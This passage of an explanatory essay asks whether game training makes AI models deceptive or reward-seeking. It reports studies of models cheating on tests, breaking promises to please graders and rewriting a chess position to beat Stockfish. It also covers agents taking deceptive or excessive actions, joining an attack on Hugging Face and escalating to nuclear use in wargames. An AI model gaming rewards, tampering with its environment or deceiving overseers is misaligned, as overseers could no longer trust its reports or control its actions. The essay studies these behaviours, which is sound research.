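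A version of o3 from late in its RL training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader wanted honesty, a difference of 78 percentage points. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a difference of 16 points. The later version had broken the promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, so those about a grader that wanted the task finished hardly made it worse.

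Learning to cheat had a similar effect. The researchers found that the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's wishes by an average of 33 points, while a version of it that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a single model, but it is a reason not to assume that all RL produces reward-seeking.

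Part of the difference may come from how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a method that could help test this hypothesis by measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common.

With a single task in that post's toy model, reasoning about reward takes over only if it already works better than tricks specific to that task, or if it improves much faster. But reasoning about reward can also carry over from one task to another. Suppose that training is split equally among N tasks, that tricks don't carry over at all, and that a fraction c of what the model learns about pleasing graders in one task is useful in each of the others. Then for every unit of useful practice at a trick, the model gets

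1 + (N − 1)c

units of useful practice at pleasing graders. With one task this is 1, so neither approach gains on the other. With 11 tasks and c = 0.2 it is 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. Real training is less tidy, and the post's author says not to take the details of the model too seriously.

By this reasoning, a model trained on one game should learn tricks that suit that game. Training on Kuhn poker would teach it when to bet with the jack but give it little reason to think about graders.

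Training on many games would favour behaviour that helps in all of them. If every game has hidden roles, that includes concealing one's intentions and keeping track of what other players believe. People who fear game training should worry about this kind most. In a broader collection that includes puzzles and cooperative games, concealment would help only some of the time, but attention to how each game awards points would help in every game.

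Mixing games with programming and mathematics should weaken habits that are useful only against opponents. Reducing the proportion of game data would also help. In OpenAI's experiments, the amount of misalignment depended on the proportion of wrong answers in the training data, and about 200 good examples were enough to reverse the effect of training on insecure code. But the mixture would make reward-seeking more likely, because a score is the only thing all the tasks have in common. A reward-seeking model tries to win a game with sound rules, as its designers intended, but cheats on a programming task with faulty tests. So if a model trained on such a mixture became a reward-seeker, the faulty programming tasks might well be a bigger cause than the games.

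### Whether the results can be compared

The table lists the main results on language models, including two from game training. "Norm" here means a rule or expectation that applied during the task, such as an instruction to be truthful.

| Training task | What the training rewarded or taught | Did it involve breaking a norm? | What spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, Betley and colleagues | Imitating code with security flaws | Yes | Malicious answers on unrelated subjects, but rarely in smaller models |
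| Insecure code presented as educational, same study | Imitating similar code | No | No broad misalignment |
| Advice, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Inaccurate answers | Yes | Broad misalignment |
| Real coding tasks, same study | Passing tests by cheating | Yes | More deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment |
| Anthropic's production coding tasks | Passing tests by cheating | Yes | Misbehaviour on safety tests and in agent work |
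| Hacker Opus, as told by Astral Codex Ten | Success on faulty tasks | Yes | Cheating on other graded tasks |
| Advice to users, Eshuijs and colleagues | User satisfaction | Yes, with gameable users | Harmful advice to gameable users in the same setting |
| Sales, elections and social media, El and Zou | Winning over an audience | Yes, when a model made false claims | More false claims in most cases, on new examples of the same task |
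| Realistic conversations, as told by The Decoder | Truthfulness, fairness and similar traits | No | Better results on 44 of 53 tests |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Jiao and colleagues | Points, which betrayal increased | No | More selfishness in other games about money |
| Poker and other games, *SPIRAL* | Winning | No | Better reasoning, with no test of honesty |

The sizes of these effects can't be compared across studies. The models range from under a billion parameters to hundreds of billions. Some learned by imitation and others from rewards, and they trained for very different lengths of time. Hardly any two studies used the same tests, and only some studies had a control group that did similar training without the bad behaviour.

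Even the direction of the differences is hard to interpret. Three rows concern models that cheated on programming or similar tasks, and the effects ranged from almost no misbehaviour outside graded tasks to misbehaviour in realistic agent work. If one kind of training can produce such different results, a difference between one of these rows and a game row could easily have a cause other than games.

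The comparison between insecure code with and without an educational purpose is more reliable because it comes from a single study that changed little else. It suggests that breaking a norm matters, and the other rows broadly fit that pattern. But the table includes no game in which a model had to break a norm to win. It also leaves out the game training that people fear most, in which a model earns reward for deceiving someone who has not agreed to play.

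### An experiment that would isolate the effect of games

To settle the question, researchers would have to train copies of the same base model, with the same amount of computing power, on four tasks:

- a competitive board game with no hidden information
- a cooperative game in which two players share one score
- a solo puzzle, such as Sudoku
- program repair

After each round, the model would describe the round to a listener, another model that can't see the board or the code. For half the copies, the description would not affect the reward. The other half would earn a bonus whenever the listener came to believe something false, for example that a losing position was winning or that a broken program worked. This would give eight versions of the model, with the same opportunity to deceive in every task. Werewolf would be a poor choice for the competitive game because winning it already rewards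 deceit, so we couldn't separate the effect of rewarding deceit from the effect of having a rival.

All eight versions would then take the same tests outside the four tasks. These could include AI-LieDar's conversations about bad news, the o3 researchers' promise test, the division of money with a stranger, and Schreiber and Goldstein's unfinished sentences. The versions should take each test both with and without a visible grader, because Hacker Opus behaved very differently in the two cases.

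Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest using a model with more than 200 billion weights and repeating each version several times. The versions would also need similar scores on general reasoning, since a difference in capability might otherwise cause a difference in honesty. About 430 test conversations per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in lying from 5% to 10%. Detecting a 5-point difference between two such rises would take about twice as many.

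Let L be how often a version lies in the outside tests. The extra effect of rewarding deceit in a competitive game is then

(L for game with deceit − L for game without) − (L for code with deceit − L for code without)

If the bonus raised lying from 4% to 18% after training on the game but only from 4% to 10% after training on program repair, its effect would be 8 percentage points larger after the game (14 − 6). Deceit learned from a competitive game would then spread further than deceit learned from programming, and people who fear such games would be right about an important part of their case.

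If the two rises were equal, and the versions without the bonus stayed honest, the view that only the reward matters would look correct. Games could still do more harm than programming in practice, because many more of them reward deceit, but developers could avoid this by choosing games that don't. A smaller rise after game training would mean that deceit spreads less from games than from programming, perhaps because the model treats it as part of play. Studying deception in games would then be safer than studying it in realistic work.

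The versions without the bonus would test Ngo's argument more directly. If the competitive game made a model more dishonest or selfish even though nothing rewarded deceit, and the cooperative game and the puzzle did not, the likely cause would be rivalry. If the cooperative game had the same effect as the competitive one, the cause would more likely be the presence of another player. If all four tasks made the model worse than it was before training, the most likely cause would be the extra RL.

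If lying increased only when the agent could see a grader, that would suggest the agent was seeking reward. The agent would then be most dangerous in jobs where it can see how its work is scored.

If nothing changed, the sceptics would have their best evidence yet, provided the versions with the bonus had learned to deceive their listeners. The researchers could then train a ninth copy on Werewolf. If that copy also stayed honest outside the game, it would be hard to argue that playing to win makes a model of that size deceitful. If it began to lie, the likely cause would be something the simpler tasks had left out, such as keeping a secret from rivals for a whole game.

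## Whether game systems stay inside their games

A model that learned to lie in Werewolf could do little harm if it had no way to act outside the game. Sceptics rely heavily on this argument, and it holds for most famous game-playing systems. It is weaker for language models, and it doesn't address what people might later do with a trained model's weights.

### What a program can affect

On each turn, a Go program either chooses one of the 361 points on the board or passes. Even if it had learned a goal of harming its opponents, it could act on that goal only through its moves in the game.

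The number of actions a system can choose from matters less than what those actions affect. AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible actions at any moment, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. In 2019, DeepMind let it play on the game's public European servers against people who had agreed to the possibility of facing it. Some players grew suspicious after noticing that three accounts had played the same number of games, so DeepMind began switching accounts to keep the system's identity hidden. AlphaStar itself only played StarCraft, and none of its actions could delete a file, which a single short command can do on an ordinary computer.

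Even a system that only plays a game can sometimes do more than the designers intended. The hide-and-seek agents exploited faults in their world's physics, though this gave them no control over the computer running the simulation. In 2016, a human player known as SethBling went further, using only the buttons on a controller to make Super Mario World run a version of another game, Flappy Bird. A complicated video game therefore confines its players less strictly than a Go program that accepts only legal moves.

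A system can also affect the world through the people it plays with. CICERO could only give orders to its pieces and send messages, but the messages went to real people, and its excuse about a girlfriend was a false claim about life outside the game.

Language models can have very different levels of access to a computer while playing the same game. *Game Arena* (2026) describes chess matches in which a model receives the position and previous moves as text, with an instruction to play its strongest legal move. The model replies with a move, so it can do little to disrupt the game beyond naming an illegal one. A model that plays through a command line can also run programs and change files, possibly including the files that store the game.

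### The models that interfered with a chess game

*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025) tested what models do with the wider kind of access. It was written by Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. "Specification gaming" includes both reward hacking and exploiting the wording of an instruction.

The researchers told seven language models to win a chess game against Stockfish. The models played black and entered their moves through a command line (Fortune, 2025). Stockfish is far stronger than any human or these models, so they had almost no chance of winning by ordinary play.

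Some of the models interfered with the game instead. TIME reports that in hundreds of trials with each model, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere in 37% and succeeded in 6%. In one losing game, it wrote in its notes that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% of its trials and never succeeded. No other model tried without a hint from the researchers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried after being given one, while OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini did not interfere at all.

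Jeffrey Ladish, one of the researchers, told TIME that the figures were approximate because companies often change their models without telling users. o1-preview interfered more often in early tests, which the researchers left out of the final results. The rate later fell, perhaps because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. The researchers also thought they had probably underestimated how often R1 could succeed, because heavy demand for the model had limited its reasoning time.

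The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected to the word "cheating", arguing that the model solved its task with the moves available, which included rewriting the position (López, *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*). On this view, the experimenters may not have made it clear enough that the model had to play legal chess. Breaking an explicit rule would be better evidence of a problem with the model's values.

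This is a good objection to treating the result as proof of dishonesty. The instructions do matter, and *Game Arena* tells models to play their strongest move partly because a model might otherwise reasonably assume it should play a friendly game. But the objection is less reassuring about how such a model would behave at work. TIME gives the example of an assistant that finds a restaurant full and exploits a weakness in the booking system to displace another diner, which few people would think to forbid when asking for a table.

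The experiment is also weak evidence that training on games is dangerous, because none of these models had learned mainly by playing games. The researchers suspected that the behavior came from large-scale RL on difficult problems, which Ladish said trains models "to be relentless". If so, the models learned it from other tasks and carried it into chess. But RL can't be the whole explanation, since o1 and o3-mini were also trained this way and didn't interfere with the game. AlphaZero, which had trained only on chess, had no means of interfering.

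A system's access matters more than the subject of its task, as an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation showed in July 2026. About 700 agents in the evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models, according to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the investigation.

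### From gameplay recordings to robots

Even if a running program is confined to its game, anyone who has its weights, which are a file of numbers, can train the network further or connect it to something new. Training methods are even easier to reuse. AlphaStar's techniques already had possible uses in drug research, weather forecasting and factory management when DeepMind announced its results in 2019, as Kahn reported, and the driverless-car company Waymo was using a similar form of self-play.

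The main recent case of reuse is in robotics. Training robots requires examples that pair camera images with the action someone took next, and these are expensive to collect. Games can supply them cheaply, because players look at a scene, press buttons and see what happens.

Researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere built a large model, *NitroGen*, this way (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026). They used 40,000 hours of online videos from more than 1,000 games. They chose videos in which a small picture of a controller showed which buttons the player was pressing, and trained a separate network to read the button presses from that picture. NitroGen learned to produce the same presses from the image on the screen. Its design comes from a robot model, GR00T N1, without the parts for language and for sensing the robot's own state.

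As released, NitroGen can only operate a game controller. But the researchers published its weights, so other people can adapt it to control machines without asking permission. The weights also help with further training. In the researchers' tests on a game NitroGen had not seen, a version that started from those weights completed up to 52% more tasks than one trained from scratch on the same data, although the average improvement was closer to 10%.

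In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) went further by moving a model from games to robots. They recorded people playing games, then used another model to work out the key presses in more than 1,000 hours of YouTube videos. They trained a small model on this material before teaching it robot tasks. The table gives its success rates.

| Test | No game recordings | Recordings of people | Recordings and YouTube videos |
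|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects in a simulator | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Finding a route in a simulator | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Putting a cube in a box with a real arm | 70% | 80% | 80% |

Each version made 30 attempts with the real arm, so the improvement from 70% to 80% was only three extra successes. Adding the YouTube videos to the recordings helped the model navigate but made it worse at handling objects, perhaps because the videos' labels were less accurate.

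*Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (Shan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot model on recordings from 20 games. The model learned to predict a player's next key presses and mouse movements, and how the scene would look over the following second. The researchers then kept the trained weights and taught the model to control a simulated robot in the usual way, without converting any of the key presses into robot movements.

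The model succeeded in 90.55% of 2,000 attempts, compared with 85.90% for a version trained without the game stage. It did better than that version on 24 of 40 tasks and worse on 10. It put two mugs on the right plates in 30 of 50 attempts, up from 14, but put soup and tomato sauce in a basket only 24 times, down from 42. Shan and colleagues note that the game stage also gave the model more training overall, so they can't attribute the gain to the games alone.

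Companies are starting to sell such models. General Intuition trains its models on clips from Medal, a service where players share recordings of their games. The clips also record which button the player pressed and when (The Robot Report, *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots*, 2026). In September 2026, investors valued the company at $6.2 billion (Takahashi, *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*, 2026). By November, it had opened its models to a limited group of partners in gaming, simulation and robotics (ETN, *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*).

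In one demonstration, the company's agent played a shooting game similar to Fortnite for more than 100 hours. The same underlying model then steered a four-legged robot after further training on only eight minutes of real-world data. Blasting News' *General Intuition* (2026) notes that the results come from the company's own tests. If they are accurate, it may take very little extra work to make a system that acts only in games control a machine.

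Most of these models learn by copying people and earn no reward for winning, so they are not game-trained systems in the sense used here. The argument that rewarding victory leads to deceit or aggression therefore doesn't apply to them directly. They could still copy bad habits from players. People drive recklessly in games because a crash does them no harm, and a model that imitates them might do the same with a real car. Pim de Witte, General Intuition's chief executive, sees the crashes as an advantage because they give the models practice with rare events. Whether the models learn to avoid accidents or cause them will depend on which clips the company uses and how it trains the models afterwards. The robot studies by Choi, Shan and their colleagues measured whether the robot finished its task, so they can't show whether it had become more reckless.

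### Military uses

AlphaStar's success at commanding simulated armies in 2019 prompted warnings about using such systems in real wars. Noel Sharkey, a robotics researcher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, expected military analysts to take an interest in AlphaStar's strategies. He thought using such a system to plan battles would be extremely dangerous, partly because real wars provide too little data for it to learn from.

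Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wrote in The Conversation that giving a computer all of a general's responsibilities would go too far, because only people can be held accountable for decisions in war. He accepted that computers could advise generals, and welcomed this if it meant fewer civilian deaths. But he asked why companies that didn't want people to worry about AI were building programs to win virtual wars rather than more peaceful games.

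David Silver, one of AlphaStar's developers, told Kahn that DeepMind had a policy of never helping to develop military applications, and that AlphaStar had no immediate military use because StarCraft's science-fiction setting was too far from real fighting. In Film Stories' *AlphaStar AI scores Grandmaster rank in StarCraft 2*, he compared using AlphaStar for war to using a chess program that way.

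Silver was right about the finished program. AlphaStar had learned to play StarCraft, which would be of little use to an army. Walsh's own examples also had little to do with games. He described drones that use computer vision to find and kill people, and scheduling software that helped the United States move its forces before the Gulf War of 1991.

Militaries can still use the methods that train game systems, because they can build games that resemble the fighting they expect. In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest of simulated dogfights. A program from the company Heron Systems, trained with RL, beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five rounds to none. The program was given the other aircraft's exact position, which a pilot in a real fight would not have.

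Software trained in simulators then moved into real aircraft. In December 2022, AI programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in September 2023 they used it to practise dogfighting against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. The flights showed that practice against simulated opponents can prepare software for a real machine if the simulator is accurate enough, though the programs did not come from a commercial video game.

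Walsh noted that generals, too, had long used computers to try out strategies in wargames. Language models can now play the commanders. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five general-purpose models run imaginary countries in a simulated crisis. All five showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The researchers had not trained the models on the wargame, so a military could run into this problem with an ordinary language model.

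Company policies have changed since Silver gave his assurance. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its rules for customers. In February 2025, Google, which owns DeepMind, removed a promise not to develop AI for weapons from its AI principles. Neither change means that a particular game-playing system has been used in war. But such promises protect people only while companies keep them, and the same is true of de Witte's promise that General Intuition will not allow lethal uses of its models.

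Military use is a different danger from the one that worries Ngo, which is that a system will learn a bad disposition in play. When an air force uses a dogfighting program to shoot down aircraft, the danger comes from the program's capability, and the program does what its owners want. A program with a bad disposition might keep attacking after an order to break off, because its training had never rewarded it for letting an opponent escape.

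The difference affects how much of the danger we should blame on games. Suppose one program learned to fly in simulated dogfights and another learned by copying recordings of pilots. If both were equally capable and equally available, an air force could do the same harm with either, so the potential for misuse wouldn't be a risk specific to games. But the program trained in simulation may be easier to build, because it can lose thousands of simulated dogfights at little expense, while there are few recordings of real ones. Game-like training may therefore be one of the easiest ways to produce combat skills, which is a reason to control who gets the resulting systems even if they obey every order.

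Some of these skills already appear in general game-playing agents. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports that its agent, which learned from a wide range of games, peeked round corners, dodged projectiles and adjusted its aim in a shooting game it hadn't trained on. A soldier needs similar skills, but the agent was moving a character on a screen, and the test doesn't show that it could control a real weapon.

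### Games as a place to test agents

Games are separate from the world, which limits the harm a game system can do and also makes games useful for safety research. In a talk reported by ETN, Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition pointed out that nobody can teach a driverless car to avoid crashes by repeatedly driving it into a wall. A simulated car can hit the wall as often as necessary.

Games also make bad behaviour easier to measure. The computer records every move, and researchers know which player holds which card or role, so they can check whether a statement was false. They can repeat the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail, as Leibo and colleagues did with the supply of apples. They can also test whether an agent follows instructions that conflict with winning, such as an order to abandon a battle it is about to win.

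Like SIMA 2, the first version of SIMA learned to follow instructions rather than to win, as one of its developers explains in CNET's *Google Sees AI Agents Getting Into the Video Games We Play*. In such tests, an attack on command would therefore be weak evidence that the agent was aggressive, while an attack after an order to stop would be stronger evidence.

Bad conduct in a well-designed game is a useful warning, because it shows that a model will behave that way in at least one situation. Good conduct is harder to interpret, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose a model breaks a rule with probability p in each game, independently of the other games. The chance that it behaves well in all of n games is

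(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that breaks the rule in 1% of games has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 games without breaking it. So 300 clean games are fairly good evidence that a model's rate is below 1%. But a model that breaks the rule in 0.5% of games has about a 22% chance of getting through all 300. If it then did 10,000 similar jobs a day, it would break the rule about 50 times a day.

More games would reduce this uncertainty, but only for situations like those in the test. A model might behave well in chess because its developer specifically trained it not to interfere with chess programs. TIME raises this possibility about o1 and o3-mini, and notes that their clean record could instead reflect a broader improvement. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to give the models a different task with a similar opportunity to cheat, such as a programming exercise with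 a test the models could alter.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell that nothing real is at stake. Hacker Opus misbehaved mainly where it could see a grader, and a game with a visible score might bring out conduct that never appears in ordinary work. Conversely, a model could play honestly for points and still mislead a customer when the truth would lose its owner a sale. The MACHIAVELLI adventures predicted harm poorly in the study by Eshuijs and colleagues, which fits this concern.

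When METR (2026) assessed the danger from advanced agents, it gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour or to tests of a model's tendencies. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or excessive actions to finish them or to appear to have finished. It knew of no agents that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. A developer that wants to know how an agent will treat customers should therefore use games to find problems early, then watch the agent do real tasks while its access is still limited.
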